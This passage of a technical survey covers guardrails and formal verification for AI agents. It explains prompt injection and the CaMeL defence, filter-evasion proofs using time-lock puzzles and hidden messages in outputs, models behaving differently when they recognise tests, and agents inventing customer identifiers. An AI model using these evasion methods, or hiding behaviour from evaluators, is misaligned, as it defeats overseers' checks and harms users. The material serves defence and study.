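With the guardrails on, there were no violations. This was guaranteed because the same checks both defined and blocked violations, and the count left out every requirement that code couldn't enforce. The agents also didn't complete fewer tasks, which is more informative. The improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but the two on τ²-Bench could be due to chance.

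The recorded runs suggest that blocking can help because the agent gets an error message that names the broken rule and can then try something else. Without a guardrail, the agent may perform the forbidden action and finish with the wrong result.

Violations were much more common when a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. In 50 medical tasks of this kind, 62% of the unguarded runs broke an enforceable rule. The figure was 78% when the agent had general web-request tools instead of eight specific ones.

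### Requirements that code could not enforce

The researchers could not handle four kinds of requirements. The first concerned tone, such as staying neutral. The second was a ban on making things up. The third covered conversational procedure, such as asking for a passenger's details before asking about the trip. The fourth required common sense. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the passenger explicitly asks for it, but passengers can ask in too many ways to list.

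Engineers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but a passenger who writes "I want money for the delay" would have to be told to type "compensation" instead. For the booking procedure, they suggest a separate agent for each stage, so that the second can't start until the first has collected the passenger's details.

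Asking the user to confirm an action can resolve some questions of intent. If the AI is untrusted, the program must write the question itself, using the actual arguments of the call. Otherwise the agent could ask "Shall I change your seat?" and cancel the trip when the user agrees. Even a correct question doesn't help if the user agrees without reading it.

For the remaining requirements, such as the ban on made-up information, Hong and colleagues recommend neural guardrails, which can reduce errors but not rule them out.

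### Keeping instructions apart from data

An agent that reads emails or web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. The language model receives these instructions in the same form as its user's request and may follow them.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, separates control flow (the steps a program performs) from data flow (the values passed between them). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL writes tool plans in a restricted version of Python and checks each tool call based partly on where the data came from.

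Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The plan could be:

```
mail    = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = extract_address(mail)
report  = open_file("report.pdf")
send(to=address, attachment=report)
```

Separating control from data then works as follows:

1. The system writes the plan from the user's request alone, before it opens the email.
2. It runs the plan. The email can supply an address, but an instruction such as "delete all files" has no effect because the plan contains no deletion.
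3. Each value keeps a label that records its origin. The report comes from the user's private files, and the address comes from an outside email.
4. Before *send* runs, a check compares the labels with a policy. For example, a private file may go to an address from an outside email only if the user confirms it.

The last step matters because an attacker who can't add a step can still change a value. If Bob's email contains the attacker's address, the plan would send the report to that address.

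Data can also affect which steps run. Suppose the plan sends the report only if the email contains "approved". The person who wrote the email then controls whether the report goes out, although the email supplies no argument to *send*. A complete analysis has to label the decision as well as the arguments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that this is difficult in Python, partly because errors can change which steps run. For instance, an attacker could write an address that causes an error and makes the program skip a step.

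The labels don't show whether the agent has understood the request. If Bob's email contains two addresses and the agent extracts the wrong one, that address has the same origin label as the right one. The system can only ask the user which one to use.

### Checking actions with a solver

A few `if` statements are enough for the flown-flight rule. When many rules interact, a program called a solver can check them together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, present a design in which a solver checks every action before it happens:

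1. The agent outputs its action in a fixed format, such as "transfer, 200".
2. A fixed table, with no language model involved, translates the action into a logical formula.
3. The solver combines this formula with the current state and the safety rules, which Wu and colleagues call axioms.
4. If the formulas contradict each other, the system blocks the action. Otherwise it performs the action and updates the state.

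In one of their examples, the state consists of the total amount sent so far, $o$, the daily limit, $\ell$, and the agent's privilege level, $p$. At the start $o = 0$, $\ell = 500$ and $p = 1$. The rules are

$$o \le \ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell \ne 500 \Rightarrow p \ge 10.$$

An agent that tries to get around the limit might produce this run:

| Proposed action | State if performed | Decision |
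|---|---|---|
| transfer 200 | $o = 200$ | perform |
| transfer 200 | $o = 400$ | perform |
| transfer 200 | $o = 600$ | block, since 600 > 500 |
| set the limit to 1,000 | $\ell = 1000,\ p = 1$ | block, since 1 < 10 |

A guard that looked at each transfer separately would have allowed all three. The written rules work only if amounts are not negative. A transfer of −300 would lower the recorded total and allow more to be transferred, so the format has to exclude negative amounts.

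The solver's test is also weaker than it may seem. It looks for *some* outcome that satisfies the rules, whereas safety requires that *every* possible outcome does. If an action left out the amount, the solver could set it to 0 and find no contradiction, while the bank's software might send 5,000. Let $s$ be the current state, $T$ the formula for the action, and $\Phi'$ the rules applied to the next state. The test that guarantees safety is that

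$$s \land T \land \neg\Phi' \quad\text{has no solution.}$$

If the state and the action fully determine the next state, as in the transfer example, any action that passes Wu and colleagues' test also passes this one.

Their theorem states that the system never leaves the states permitted by the axioms. The proof is by induction: the first state satisfies the axioms, a blocked action changes nothing, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has checked. The proof assumes that the agent can't bypass or alter the checker. It also assumes "Structured Intent Fidelity", a term the paper never defines precisely but uses to conclude that the real action does exactly what the formula describes.

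This assumption leaves out two problems. One is that the tool may interpret a value differently from the formula. If the formula counts 200 as dollars and the bank's software treats it as euros, the proof is about the wrong amount. Engineers can address this by inspecting and testing the tool.

It is harder to ensure that the solver's facts are true and that its rules capture what people intend. Suppose a rule permits transfers only for refunds, and the agent's output includes the field "purpose: refund". The solver treats this field as a fact, although it is only the untrusted agent's claim. Even if every field is accurate, a payment of 200 to the wrong plumber still obeys the transfer limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating open-ended intentions into logic is an unsolved problem, and that an agent can exploit any danger the axioms omit.

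Using a language model for the translation doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. For the rest, a solver would give a precise answer about the wrong formula.

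Wu and colleagues tested the transfer example with five models. Their guardrail classified every run correctly, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds and was right in 43% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In another test, the rules barred an agent from the public internet once it had read confidential data. The agent read the data and tried to reach the internet, then stopped trying after twelve rounds. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence.

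### Safe actions and completed tasks

A check before each action can enforce safety rules, but it can't make an agent complete its task. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule.

The main evidence on guardrails for language-model agents comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks. A verifier checked each proposed action, and the agent could revise any action the verifier rejected. The verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals in one retail setting, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

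Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate to the agents finding other unsafe routes. The detailed results suggest that the verifier also missed the main problem. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models, 21.2% of retail tasks succeeded without a verifier and 21.5% with one that had the policy. Almost every success involved a violation in both cases.

In most of the violations, the agent made up an identifier. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with ZIP code 12345. The benchmark's software accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. An audit found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so the interception figure probably leaves out most of these cases.

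The verifier was the same language model that ran the agent. After three rejections in a row, the system performed the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. Sah and colleagues propose a symbolic check that rejects any identifier not retrieved by an earlier tool call. No tool has retrieved a customer's name and ZIP code, so the check would have to search the customer's messages for them.

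Hong and colleagues' agents coped much better with refusals, but they ran on stronger models, and their guardrails explained each refusal. The two studies also count different violations, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main conclusions as "Very Low", meaning that new studies are likely to change the numbers substantially. Each of the seven rests on only one or two studies.

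### Agents that work together

Agents that share resources can get stuck as a group even when each follows its own rules. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to find such problems before the agents run. A language model turns a task description into a protocol that specifies which messages each agent may send and which resources it may lock. TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, then explores every order of events within set limits. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol.

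In a typical error, a coordinator expects one message from each worker and stops once it has received them all. If a worker's tool fails, the worker sends a second message after the coordinator has stopped, then waits forever for an answer. Tests in which no tool fails would never show this error, but the model checker finds it because the model includes tool failures.

The researchers tried the method on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and no check took more than a minute. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs.

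They then compared four ways of running the agents on all the tasks:

| Arrangement | All objectives met | Deadlock or endless loop |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the instructions, plus a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator controls all coordination | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents coordinate in a shared chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator was the best at preventing deadlock, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed. The monitor was less strict. It rejected messages and locks that the protocol didn't include, but it left the order of steps to the agents. Deadlocks still happened with a verified protocol because the model checker had verified a particular order, which the agents were not forced to follow.

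Xia and colleagues measured the effect of verification alone by comparing verified and unverified protocols for 15 tasks, with the monitor running in both cases. Verification reduced the share of runs that deadlocked or looped endlessly from 31.1% to 14.1%. Verification covers only coordination, so agents that never block each other can still write a bad report. For the hardest tasks, some repairs simplified the protocol so that the check would finish in time, which sometimes removed behaviour the task needed.

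Joining two systems can also break properties that each has alone. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) models standards for communication between agents and tools, including MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents delegate work to each other. When a shared program connects the two standards, a malicious instruction in a tool's output can lead an agent to delegate more authority than it was given. The paper reports 20 violations of this general kind in five combined models, but describes its results as preliminary. The connecting program adds events that neither standard's model includes, so anyone who joins two verified systems has to check the combination too.

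### Are content filters doomed to fail?

Many guardrails try to judge whether a text is harmful. Two theoretical papers argue that these guardrails can't be fully reliable, and both draw broad conclusions about AI safety. Neither result prevents a guardrail from enforcing the flown-flight rule.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. The theorem states that for any checker there is a truth about banned prompts that the checker can never verify. The version for an ideal AI assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Its proof goes as follows:

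1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are infinitely many banned prompts but only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, so the statement is true of some banned prompt.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some banned prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
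3. Writing the number $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow, because the true statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is banned. For example, a policy that bans every prompt containing the word "bomb" bans infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a simple text search recognises them all. A second theorem covers prompts of limited length and uses the same kind of statement, so it doesn't support the conclusion either.

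Vassilev counts approval steps and other controls on actions among the guardrails that the theorems cover. But the flown-flight check only reads a finite record and returns yes or no, so it never needs to prove anything about the length of programs. Even when a rule is hard to decide, a guardrail can block every action that it can't prove safe. Incompleteness then causes it to block some useful actions but doesn't let a forbidden one through.

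Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone. Attackers can also hide requests in stories, in pictures made of text characters, or in a conversation that escalates gradually. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the filters.

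Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about harmful prompts that relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver must calculate $r^{2^t}$ modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. For $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can reduce the exponent $2^{10}$ to 4 and calculate $2^4 = 16$ directly. With large enough numbers, the solver needs a long time, while the creator can still calculate the answer quickly.

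The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, with the solution as the key.
2. A program that generates innocent prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle and the encrypted request instead, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter examines the prompt but doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle. To the filter, the prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one.
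4. The model, which the proof constructs for this purpose, recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Ball and colleagues prove several versions:

| Type of filter | Filters that fail | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | those that run much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles exist; there are many possible innocent prompts; the model can decode the hidden request |
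| Prompt filter, when the model cooperates with the attacker | all that run in polynomial time | standard encryption is secure; the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key |
| Output filter | all efficient ones, even if slower than the model | time-lock puzzles exist; the model hides messages in its output; the filter can't consult the standard that defines harm |

The theorems show that suitable models exist, but not that ordinary language models behave this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed equally artificial. A company that uses a model it didn't train has some reason to worry, because querying the model can't rule out such hidden behaviour.

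The results about prompt filters don't affect a check on actions. A hidden request may get past the filter and make the agent act against its user, but the proof for the flown-flight rule holds even if the agent is hostile.

Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. For example, a filter can check a flight cancellation against the database, which shows whether the flight has departed. But an agent could encode a customer's password in the wording of an email, and there may be no efficient filter that can distinguish that email from a harmless one. A guardrail can still control who receives the email, or stop the agent from sending any email to outsiders after it has read the password.

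## Comparison with testing

Code can enforce a rule about cancelled flights, but much of an agent's behaviour falls outside any such rule. The main evidence about that behaviour, and about everything a proof assumes, comes from running the system and recording what happens. If no failures occur, statistical methods can measure fairly precisely how strong that evidence is.

### What a clean record supports

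Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \iff n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

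Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. After 300 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 1% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.5% is still possible, because it would produce no complications in 300 operations 22% of the time.

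The same calculation works for a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate per hour. After $t$ hours without a failure, the upper bound on that rate is $3/t$. To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

Targets like this are common in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that one catastrophic failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so the target isn't excessive.

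They also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. A stronger conclusion must come from what the observer believed before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence that could justify a strong enough belief.

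### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers can test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so this is how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure:

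| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Simulation can help if it runs faster than real time. Let $R$ be the time needed to test one input, $K$ the number of inputs per hour of real operation, $t$ the length of the mission in hours, and $P$ the allowed probability of failure. The expected testing time is then about

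$$D = \frac{RKt}{P}.$$

Butler and Finelli saw little hope in this for flight control, which handles at least ten inputs per second. But an insulin pump that takes a reading every five minutes has only 12 inputs per hour. If a computer could simulate each input in 0.1 seconds, the same target would take about 380 years on one computer, or two weeks on 10,000. Computing time would no longer be the obstacle, but the result would depend on whether the simulated patients behave like real ones, which a proof also assumes in its environment premise.

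Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem either. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, six fixes reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

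Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every team.

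When a guardrail uses one language model to check another, developers can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both fail unless they have evidence that the models make mistakes independently. At very low error rates, getting that evidence would take as much testing as would be needed for the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though joint failures were a thousand times more common than they would be if failures were independent.

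### What Waymo's record can show

Testing works much better for moderate failure rates, such as those of Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo has published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo reports the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, from which the approximate totals follow. The last column below allows for chance variation in Waymo's count, but treats the human estimate as exact:

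| Type of crash | Human estimate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,030 | about 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The evidence for fewer injuries is strong because injuries are common enough to count. Serious injuries are rarer, so the range is wider, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

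Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. If the cars drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even that record would not show with 95% confidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than the average driver.

Waymo's safety record also depends on where its cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026)). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate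 was higher than that of human drivers (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)), so an estimate based only on the Phoenix figures would have been too optimistic there. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software in general. A program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Every statistical bound in this section depends on future use resembling the tests.

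### Why tests of language models give weaker bounds

People rarely try to make Waymo's cars crash, but an agent that reads email may receive a message that an attacker wrote to make it break a rule. If the agent handles 3,000 ordinary emails without a violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one violation per 1,000 emails, but only for emails drawn from the same source. The bound does not cover an attacker who finds one message that works and sends it every day.

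Hong and colleagues' unguarded medical agents broke rules far more often when a simulated user tried to manipulate them, and a more skilful attacker might cause even more violations. A proof that puts RUN in the AI's place already accounts for any attacker.

Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model receives more information that could reveal a test than an engine does. An invented company name, an old date or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave may be enough. If a model recognises tests and is more careful in them, passing any number of them gives no bound on its behaviour in use.

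Training could have made the model more careful with prompts that look like tests, even without a plan to deceive anyone. Testers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by replaying records of real work.

A single score can also hide how consistent a model is. If two models each answer 98% of a benchmark's questions correctly, one may fail the same 2% every time, while the other makes a random mistake on any question 2% of the time. If each question is asked ten times and only those answered correctly every time count, the first model still scores 98%, but the second scores about 82%, since $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$.

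Passing each test case once is therefore weak evidence that an agent will never break a rule. An agent that refuses once to cancel a partly flown trip may still agree the next time, or when the passenger words the request differently. It would have to refuse the same request 300 times in a row to put the upper bound on its failure rate for that request at 1%, and the bound wouldn't cover other wordings. The check in the cancellation function gives the same answer every time because it never reads the wording.

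### The two kinds of evidence side by side

| Question | Tests without a failure | Proof with the AI modelled as RUN |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | The whole real system, in situations like those tested | Every sequence of actions the interface permits, for the stated rule |
| What is assumed? | Future use resembles the tests | The interface, environment, monitor and requirement premises |
| What does a violation in use mean? | Bad luck within the bound, or use that differs from the tests | At least one premise is false |
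| What if developers update the AI? | The old results may no longer apply | The proof still applies if the interface is the same |
| Is the system useful? | Tests can measure this | The proof gives no answer |

The row on updates matters most for language models because developers replace them often. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a change meant to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. The only remedy they saw was to run the new version for a long time. Test results from the old version give some reason to expect a similar new version to behave well, but nobody has the measure of similarity needed to quantify that expectation. A proof with RUN avoids this problem unless the update changes the interface, for example by giving the AI a new tool.

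Tests have the advantage when the designers have overlooked something. A test of a real pump can fail because of a loose connector, a slow battery or a bug in the settings menu, even if no model includes any of these. Researchers found the bugs around verified software by testing.

A proof alone also can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion. If an engineer is 99% sure that all four premises are true, there is still a 1% chance that the proof doesn't apply to the real system and so gives no information about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for errors in the proof itself. They expected better techniques to reduce those errors, but considered the gap between the formal description and the real world more fundamental.

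In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The record of the seL4 kernel suggests there is now at least one, although its proofs still depend on assumptions about hardware.

### Testing the premises

If a proof covers everything the AI can do, engineers can test the proof's premises instead of the AI. For example, the pump's takeover threshold depends on $e$, the largest amount by which a glucose sensor reading can be too low. If engineers compare 3,000 readings with laboratory blood tests and none is too low by more than $e$, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one bad reading in 1,000. A pump that takes a reading every five minutes takes about 2,000 a week, so there could still be two bad readings a week.

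The proof assumes that there are none. The engineers can choose a larger $e$, add a second sensor, or replace the claim "glucose never reaches 9" with a bound on the probability that it does.

The readings must also be independent for the rule to apply. If the 3,000 readings came from ten sensors, they would provide a lot of evidence about random noise but little about manufacturing faults. A manufacturing fault like the one in the recalled sensors affects all of a sensor's readings, so there would be only ten trials for faults, and the upper bound on the share of faulty sensors would be about 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since the approximation $3/n$ is poor for so few trials.)

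### Error rates in place of a network

Engineers can also put test results inside a formal model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) did this for TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's vision network, by replacing the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates.

The rates come from images for which the true position was known. These are the results for the plane's heading:

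| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model picks an estimate at random with these probabilities. The controller then chooses a command and the plane moves. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. For 30 steps, this calculation took less than 0.1 seconds, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

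Each entry in the table has a sampling error. If the images are independent, the 67.5% is accurate to about one percentage point and the 51.6% to about two. None of the 2,101 images of a plane pointing left led to an estimate of "right", so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The mistake can matter because the controller turns the plane left when the estimate is "in the centre and pointing right". If the plane is already pointing left, that turn takes it beyond the 35-degree limit.

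The researchers used another program to calculate confidence intervals for the whole system, but it could handle at most four steps within two hours, and only when they left out the mistakes that never appeared in the images. For one property over three steps, they could calculate the interval both ways, and the results differed little.

They also assume that the images represent the conditions the plane will meet and that those conditions don't change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark ones and showed how much the network's accuracy can change with the lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was in the centre and pointing straight, the network judged most bright images correctly.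 In dark images, it more often reported that the plane was in the centre and pointing left (621 images) than that it was pointing straight (499).

Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of leaving the safe range over two periods of 20 steps each. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight:

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
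| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a plane that taxis only by day and far too low for one that taxis only at night. An operator with separate figures for day and night could decide to restrict the system to daylight.

Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for when nobody knows the order of light and dark periods in advance. If the probability of an error in each period is at most $\epsilon$, given that the plane starts the period in a suitable range of conditions and is again in that range at the end if no error occurs, then the probability over $k$ periods is at most

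$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

They could prove this with $\epsilon = 0.306$ for bright and dark periods in any order. After ten periods the bound is 97%, which is valid but of little use. They recommend taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the model of the plane is so coarse.

Splitting the images makes the model fit each condition better, but leaves fewer images for each estimate. The probabilities for bright and dark are still point estimates with sampling error, and rare mistakes are more likely to be missing from a smaller set. Rain, snow and a dirty lens would each need their own images, and the model has no error rate for a condition that nobody thought to photograph.

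For the monitor that enforces the weakest assumption on the same aircraft, error rates are used only to predict how often it will stop the plane. If the rates are wrong, passengers may wait longer on the taxiway, but the safety proof still holds.

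## Comparison with examining the network itself

The table of error rates for TaxiNet records how often the network was wrong on certain images, but not why. Researchers can also look inside a network. Some use its weights to prove how it will behave, and others search its activations for signs of a problem. If either method worked well enough, the system would rely less on the outside guardrail.

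### A proof about three neurons

A trained network is a long formula with known numbers in it, so a program can in principle prove things about it. Suppose the insulin pump's AI doser were a network with one input, the glucose reading $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-6), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

The two hidden neurons are ReLUs, meaning that they replace negative values with 0. The pump injects a unit of insulin if $y > 0$. If the network makes it inject at every reading from 6 to 8, Martin's pump needs no guard against high glucose.

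Interval bound propagation tries to prove this by replacing each number with a range and carrying the ranges through the network:

| Readings | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| 6 to 7 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 to 8 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The first row does not prove that $y$ is positive, because its calculated range includes negative values. The lower end of that range combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs at a reading of 6, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs at 8, although no single reading gives both. Splitting the readings into two halves reduces this error, and the lower end is then positive for both halves. This proves that $y$ is positive for every reading, because the true output always lies inside the calculated range.

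A solver can also split the problem into cases by which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is linear in each case, so standard methods can solve it exactly. In this example, both ReLUs are on for every reading above 6, and $y$ is always 1.5. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, so a solver has to avoid most of the splits. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 with Reluplex, and much of the present field grew from it. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Katz and colleagues tried it on networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

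### What verifiers can now prove

Since 2020 the developers of such tools have met in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates tighter bounds than plain intervals and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. These are some of its results:

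| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate is valid in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a region get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to an image leaves the label unchanged | 123 | 0 | 77 |
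| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | A change to chosen pixels leaves the label unchanged | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Every ACAS Xu check now finishes within the time limit of about two minutes. Verifying the network is therefore a realistic alternative or addition to a guardrail for a controller with a few inputs.

Each proof in the VGG16 result covers only one photograph and small changes to it, so the advance in scale is more limited than it looks. A proof also doesn't show that the photograph's original label was correct.

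Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. I would trust the figure of 123 more, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, and the designers of this benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect. The winner had one, and the runner-up, which a team built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, which the networks don't use.

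One benchmark concerns an aircraft on a taxiway. It lacks a mathematical model of the camera, so it uses a second network to generate images from the plane's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. The winner decided all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

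### "The answer is harmless"

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For photographs, "every image within 1/255 of this one at each pixel" is a reasonable set of inputs because people can hardly see the difference. Text has no equivalent, because adding "never" to "take these with alcohol" reverses the advice, while rewording the whole sentence can leave its meaning unchanged.

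A condition on the output is even harder to write, because it would have to be true of harmless answers and false of harmful ones. A program that could evaluate this condition would already be a perfect filter.

The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate a partial workaround for the first problem. Their designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. The classifier mislabeled at least one point in 61% of the boxes.

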